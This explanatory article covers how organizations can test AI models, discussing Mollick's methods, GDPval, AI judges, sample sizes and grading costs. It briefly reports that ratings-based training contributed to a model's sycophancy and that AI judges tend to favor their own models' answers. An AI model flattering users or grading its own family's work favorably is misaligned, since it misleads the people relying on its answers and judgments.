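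Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 versions inflates the score even if all are equally good. If their scores differ only by chance, the highest will be about two standard errors above the true value on average.

Companies can also train for the voters' taste. Singh and colleagues found that a model's win rate on a test with prompts similar to Arena's rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when they increased the share of Arena data in its training from zero to 70%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models competed on the site, and they disclosed this conflict of interest.

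A buyer who tests a model by hand avoids selective publication because they see every result. But a model trained to win quick approval can still win the buyer's. OpenAI suspects that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training contributed to its sycophancy problem.

These cases give some reason to trust a bad impression more than a good one, since OpenAI's testers were right to be uneasy and the METR programmers' satisfaction was misplaced. A buyer who dislikes a model's answers should find out why, but liking them is not a reason to skip checking the work.

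### Limits of Mollick's own trials

Mollick admits that his method is idiosyncratic. Answers vary between runs, so a comparison between models is unfair unless the tester is rigorous. A better prompt might also have produced a better answer. Most importantly, he wrote, "we are relying on our feelings rather than real measures."

Several of Mollick's published results come from a single attempt. For example, Fable 5.2 made a video for his readers from one prompt with no feedback. This shows that the model can make such a video, but not how often it would succeed.

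He also had both Fable models before the public did, so readers could not immediately repeat his tests, and some still can't afford to. The education writer Stephen Downes, commenting on Mollick's November 2026 post, said that using Fable for more than a few minutes was beyond his budget, so he had to assume that Mollick was honest, which he thought was fair. The physician Eric Topol wrote in the introduction to *Ethan Mollick on AI* (2026), a recorded conversation, that no AI company funds Mollick. But companies still do him a favor when they give him early access, and they can withhold it.

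In June 2026, Fable worked for nine and a half hours on Concord, a program that compares human and AI judgments of messy research data. Mollick found some errors and had Fable correct them, but he had spent only an hour with the results when he published. He expected a software engineer to remove the remaining bugs. A commenter on Hacker News called that assumption dangerous and unrealistic.

### Can an organization rely on vibes?

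Mollick's acceptance of "vibes alone" in May 2025 does not fit easily with his warning to organizations six months later. Although the earlier advice was meant for an in-house team of experts who would also use objective tests, it still let a test consist only of an expert's impression.

Mollick's later advice, from November, is better suited to finding faults that appear only as a pattern. An expert who reads one 45-page analysis can find its mistakes, but can't tell from it whether the model consistently favors risky ideas. Mollick saw such differences only when he had several models rate the same dubious business idea ten times each. The November advice still relies on expert judgment, but the experts compare models on the same realistic tasks over repeated runs.

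## Building and running an organization's own test

In Mollick's "job interview" for AI, an organization chooses real tasks, runs each candidate model on them several times, asks experts to grade the results and compares the models head to head. Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that companies tend to treat choosing a model as a technology and cost decision and settle for one that is good enough. He thinks they would be more careful about hiring a person to advise hundreds of employees.

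### Who runs the test

Mollick gives this job to the Lab, an in-house team of subject experts and technologists. He suggests recruiting employees who have already found good uses for AI and shared them with colleagues. He wrote in One Useful Thing that the team should work completely or mostly on AI. Senior leaders offer some guidance, but the Lab decides what to measure and how.

These recruits know the firm's work, but as enthusiasts they may want AI to do well, so it is safer to have colleagues outside the Lab grade the results.

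### GDPval as a template

Mollick's model for a real-world test is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark he praises for its blind grading and experienced task writers. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. OpenAI published 220 of them.

Each task is a request for a finished product, such as a report or spreadsheet, and usually comes with reference files. At least three people reviewed every task, including one from the same occupation who checked that a colleague could complete it with the materials supplied. Organizations should copy this check, because a task that depends on something only its writer knows will make every model look bad.

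On the public tasks, each model made three attempts, and three experts compared each attempt with a human professional's work, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. The experts chose the better work or declared a tie. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognizable styles. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The best of the seven models in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, beat or tied the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Scores have since risen a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, gave these figures:

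| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI did not include GDPval in its results for GPT-6 Astra in September.

The graders' written reasons are more useful to a buyer than the overall score. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models lost most often because they did not fully follow instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 was especially good at layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. A firm that sends slides to clients might reasonably give layout more weight than a firm that files forms.

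OpenAI also had other experts re-examine tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In 23% of cases, unlike the first grader, they preferred GPT-5's work. An organization's graders should likewise record how serious each failure is, since a dull memo and a wrong diagnosis otherwise both count as one loss.

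### Making the tasks realistic

GDPval's tasks are better defined than most office work. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in Epoch AI's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even very high scores would not show that AI could do whole jobs. The tasks supply all the necessary information, and the model gets one request and hands in one result. Nobody changes their mind halfway through or asks for a revision. They still expect progress on GDPval to go along with real usefulness, mainly for people who delegate separate pieces of work to AI and check the results.

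The choice of tasks can greatly affect the score. In February 2026 the best model scored 74% on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average, the best score was 4%. Those projects are mostly multimedia work, such as animations and product designs, so their length only partly explains the low score.

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-5 with less complete instructions. They cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

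This objection matters less to a buyer who is only choosing between two models. But the model that is better on tidy tasks may not be better on messy ones, so an organization should write its test requests the way its staff write real ones. It can also add irrelevant files, as APEX-Agents does.

Past work is a good source of tasks because the organization knows how it turned out. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, had one of his best engineers rewrite part of a faulty app. He gave the broken version to two models to see whether they would produce the same kind of rewrite. GPT-5.5 did and GPT-5.4 did not, according to OpenAI, which used the story in its launch announcement. This is only one task, but a company could build dozens like it.

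A model that can search the web may find information that wasn't available when an old task was written. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is much easier to write once that period is over. A firm that tests models on last year's forecast should turn off web access and check that each model's training data ends before the period the forecast covers.

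### Testing judgment

Many business questions have no correct answer to check against. Mollick's example is GuacaDrone, an invented company that delivers guacamole by drone. He gave several models a short pitch and asked each one ten times to rate the idea's viability from 1 to 10.

Each model rated the idea quite consistently, but ratings varied widely between models. Grok and Microsoft Copilot rated it highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower scores. Mollick would have given it a 2 or less. He wrote in One Useful Thing that a model that consistently rates ideas 3 to 4 points higher or lower will steer a company in a different direction.

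The ten ratings show that the differences were not just random variation between runs. But they all concern one pitch, so they can't show whether Grok gives high ratings in general or only to drone delivery. They also don't show which model has better judgment, because nobody knows how GuacaDrone would have done and Mollick's own rating is one expert's opinion.

A model's average rating also matters less than its ability to tell good ideas from bad ones. Suppose one model gives good ideas a 9 and bad ones a 6, while another gives everything a 3. Only the first helps an organization choose between proposals, even though the second is more cautious.

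To measure that, an organization needs many pitches of varying quality. It could use proposals from its own files, both successes and failures, with names and dates removed so the model can't recognize them. But luck affects which proposals succeed, and the organization never learns how the ones it rejected would have done.

### Can an AI judge replace the experts?

Expert grading is slow, so many testers use AI judges. In April 2026, Mollick objected to one such test, GDPval-AA, in which Artificial Analysis gives models the 220 public GDPval tasks and has AI compare their work. At the time, the only judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026), an AI-generated report of his post on X, quotes him as saying that this method "tells us nothing." He praised Artificial Analysis for its transparency but wanted people to stop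 reporting the benchmark.

OpenAI's evidence suggests that "nothing" is too strong for AI grading in general. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Flipping a coin would give 50%. The grader therefore predicted an expert's opinion nearly as well as another expert did, although neither did it very well.

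But the same study supports Mollick's worry about relying on a single judge. OpenAI's grader was built on GPT-5, and it agreed less with the experts when it judged OpenAI's more capable models. The researchers connect this to earlier evidence that models often favor their own answers. They still recommend human experts. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably.

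The effect of such errors depends on whether they are random or consistently favor one model. Adding tasks reduces the noise from random mistakes, but it does not correct a judge's preference for one model's style, and that preference may put the wrong model first.

Artificial Analysis labels the two submissions A and B at random so that the judge does not see which model wrote which, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In June 2026 it replaced the single judge with a panel of three, which since September has consisted of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One panel member judges each comparison, so a judge's bias toward its own model family affects only some of the results. Artificial Analysis also checked the judges of a separate legal benchmark for such bias and found little. The legal benchmark's panel used different models and graded against a list of criteria,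 so the finding may not apply to GDPval-AA.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from its main Intelligence Index, though it still publishes GDPval-AA separately. It does not link any of these changes to Mollick's criticism. The panel addresses his complaint about a single judge, but the questions are still public.

An organization can use an AI judge if it first checks the judge against its own experts. The experts grade a sample of the work blind, and the Lab compares their choices with the judge's. It should look at how often they agree and whether the disagreements tend to favor one model.

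Some work can be graded without a judge. For AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis has models carry out tasks in simulated business software, and a program inspects the final state of the accounts and records. A model that breaks a rule gets zero for the task, even if it did everything else. A firm could test an agent the same way by checking that it updated the right customer's record and left the others unchanged.

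### How many tasks are enough?

Small tests often can't show which of two good models is better. In an invented example, an organization gives models A and B the same 60 tasks, once each, and an expert grades every result pass or fail. A passes 45 and B passes 39, so A leads by 10 percentage points.

Both models pass 33 of the tasks and both fail 9, so those 42 tasks don't help show which model is better. A's lead comes from the other 18, of which A alone passes 12 and B alone passes 6. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 24% of the time.

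The approximate 95% margin of error for the lead is

1.96 × √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

where a and b are the numbers of tasks that only A and only B pass, and n is the total number of tasks. For 60 tasks this gives about 14 points. A's true lead could be anywhere from 24 points to −4, which would mean that B was better. With four times as many tasks in the same proportions, the margin falls by half.

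| Invented example | 60 tasks | 240 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Passed only by A | 12 | 48 |
| Passed only by B | 6 | 24 |
| A's lead | 10 points | 10 points |
| 95% margin | ±14 points | ±7 points |
| Expert time, at one hour per grade | 120 hours | 480 hours |

The larger test shows that A is better at this kind of work, but its lead could still be anywhere from 3 to 17 points.

Running the same 60 tasks four times would also take 480 hours of grading, but it would help much less. Repeated runs measure more precisely how the models do on those 60 tasks, but they can't show whether the tasks happen to suit model A. If two-thirds of the uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from the choice of tasks and one-third from differences between runs, four runs of each task would reduce the margin from 14 points to about 12, and no number of runs could bring it below 11. Repeated runs are still necessary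 for measuring consistency.

Published rankings have the same problem. In November 2026, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* scored 1866, 1857 and 1856, with margins of error of 25 to 27 points each, so their order could easily be due to chance.

### Costs and stakes

An hour per grade may be optimistic. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work for the first time, which cost $86 at median wages. At that rate, the grading in the invented example would cost about $10,300 for 60 tasks and $41,300 for 240. Writing the tasks would cost extra, and experienced specialists earn more than the median.

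The time saved depends on how much work the firm will give the model. GDPval's public tasks took human professionals 404 minutes on average. If someone has to redo a task from scratch whenever the model fails, a model that fails 10 percentage points less often saves about 40 minutes per task. The firm would recover the 480 hours of grading after roughly 700 tasks, if it would otherwise have chosen the worse model. The larger test is therefore justified for a company with thousands of such tasks but not for a team with 50 a year.

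This calculation leaves out rare disasters, which can do far more damage than the time lost redoing work. An ordinary test is also unlikely to catch them. If a model makes no catastrophic mistakes in 60 tasks, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 5%. After 240 clean tasks, the upper limit is a little over 1%, which may still be too high for a hospital. Organizations with such risks need extra tasks designed to provoke the failures they fear most.

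A firm can spend less by starting with a small test, dropping any model that does clearly worse, and saving expert hours for the close contenders. It can also have experts compare two models' answers directly, which requires one judgment per task instead of two separate grades. Direct comparison shows which answer is better, but not whether either is good enough to use.

### Repeating the test

Retesting takes less work than the first test because the tasks already exist. If the firm has kept its earlier grades, adding one new model to the 60-task test takes another 60 hours at one run per task. But graders' standards can change as they get used to better work. The firm can check whether graders have become stricter by mixing some old answers, unlabeled, in with the new ones.

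An organization also needs to replace tasks as models master them. Artificial Analysis released at least nine versions of its Intelligence Index between January and November 2026, with changes to the tests, the weights and the judges. Whenever an organization changes its own test, it should rerun its current model, because the old score is no longer fairly comparable with new ones.

Mollick suggests another form of retesting in One Useful Thing. The Lab builds an AI system for a key business process that current models can't carry out reliably, and notes where it fails. When a new model comes out, the Lab plugs it in and tries again, so the firm has a working prototype as soon as a model is good enough.

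### How many organizations do this?

There is no good count of organizations that run tests like these. The closest evidence is *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed 306 practitioners and conducted 20 in-depth case studies of AI agents in use. It found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Human evaluation could mean anything from a blind comparison to a quick look at the output, so the share with a repeatable test of their own may be much lower. The people surveyed build agents, and they probably test more than the average buyer.

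Some technically skilled companies have their own tests. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the trading firm Jane Street reported results from its internal programming benchmarks and from evaluations of trading intuition. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, cited an internal benchmark for software testing. OpenAI chose these customers to promote its model, so their results are weak evidence about Astra, but they show that some companies already use their own tests to judge new models.
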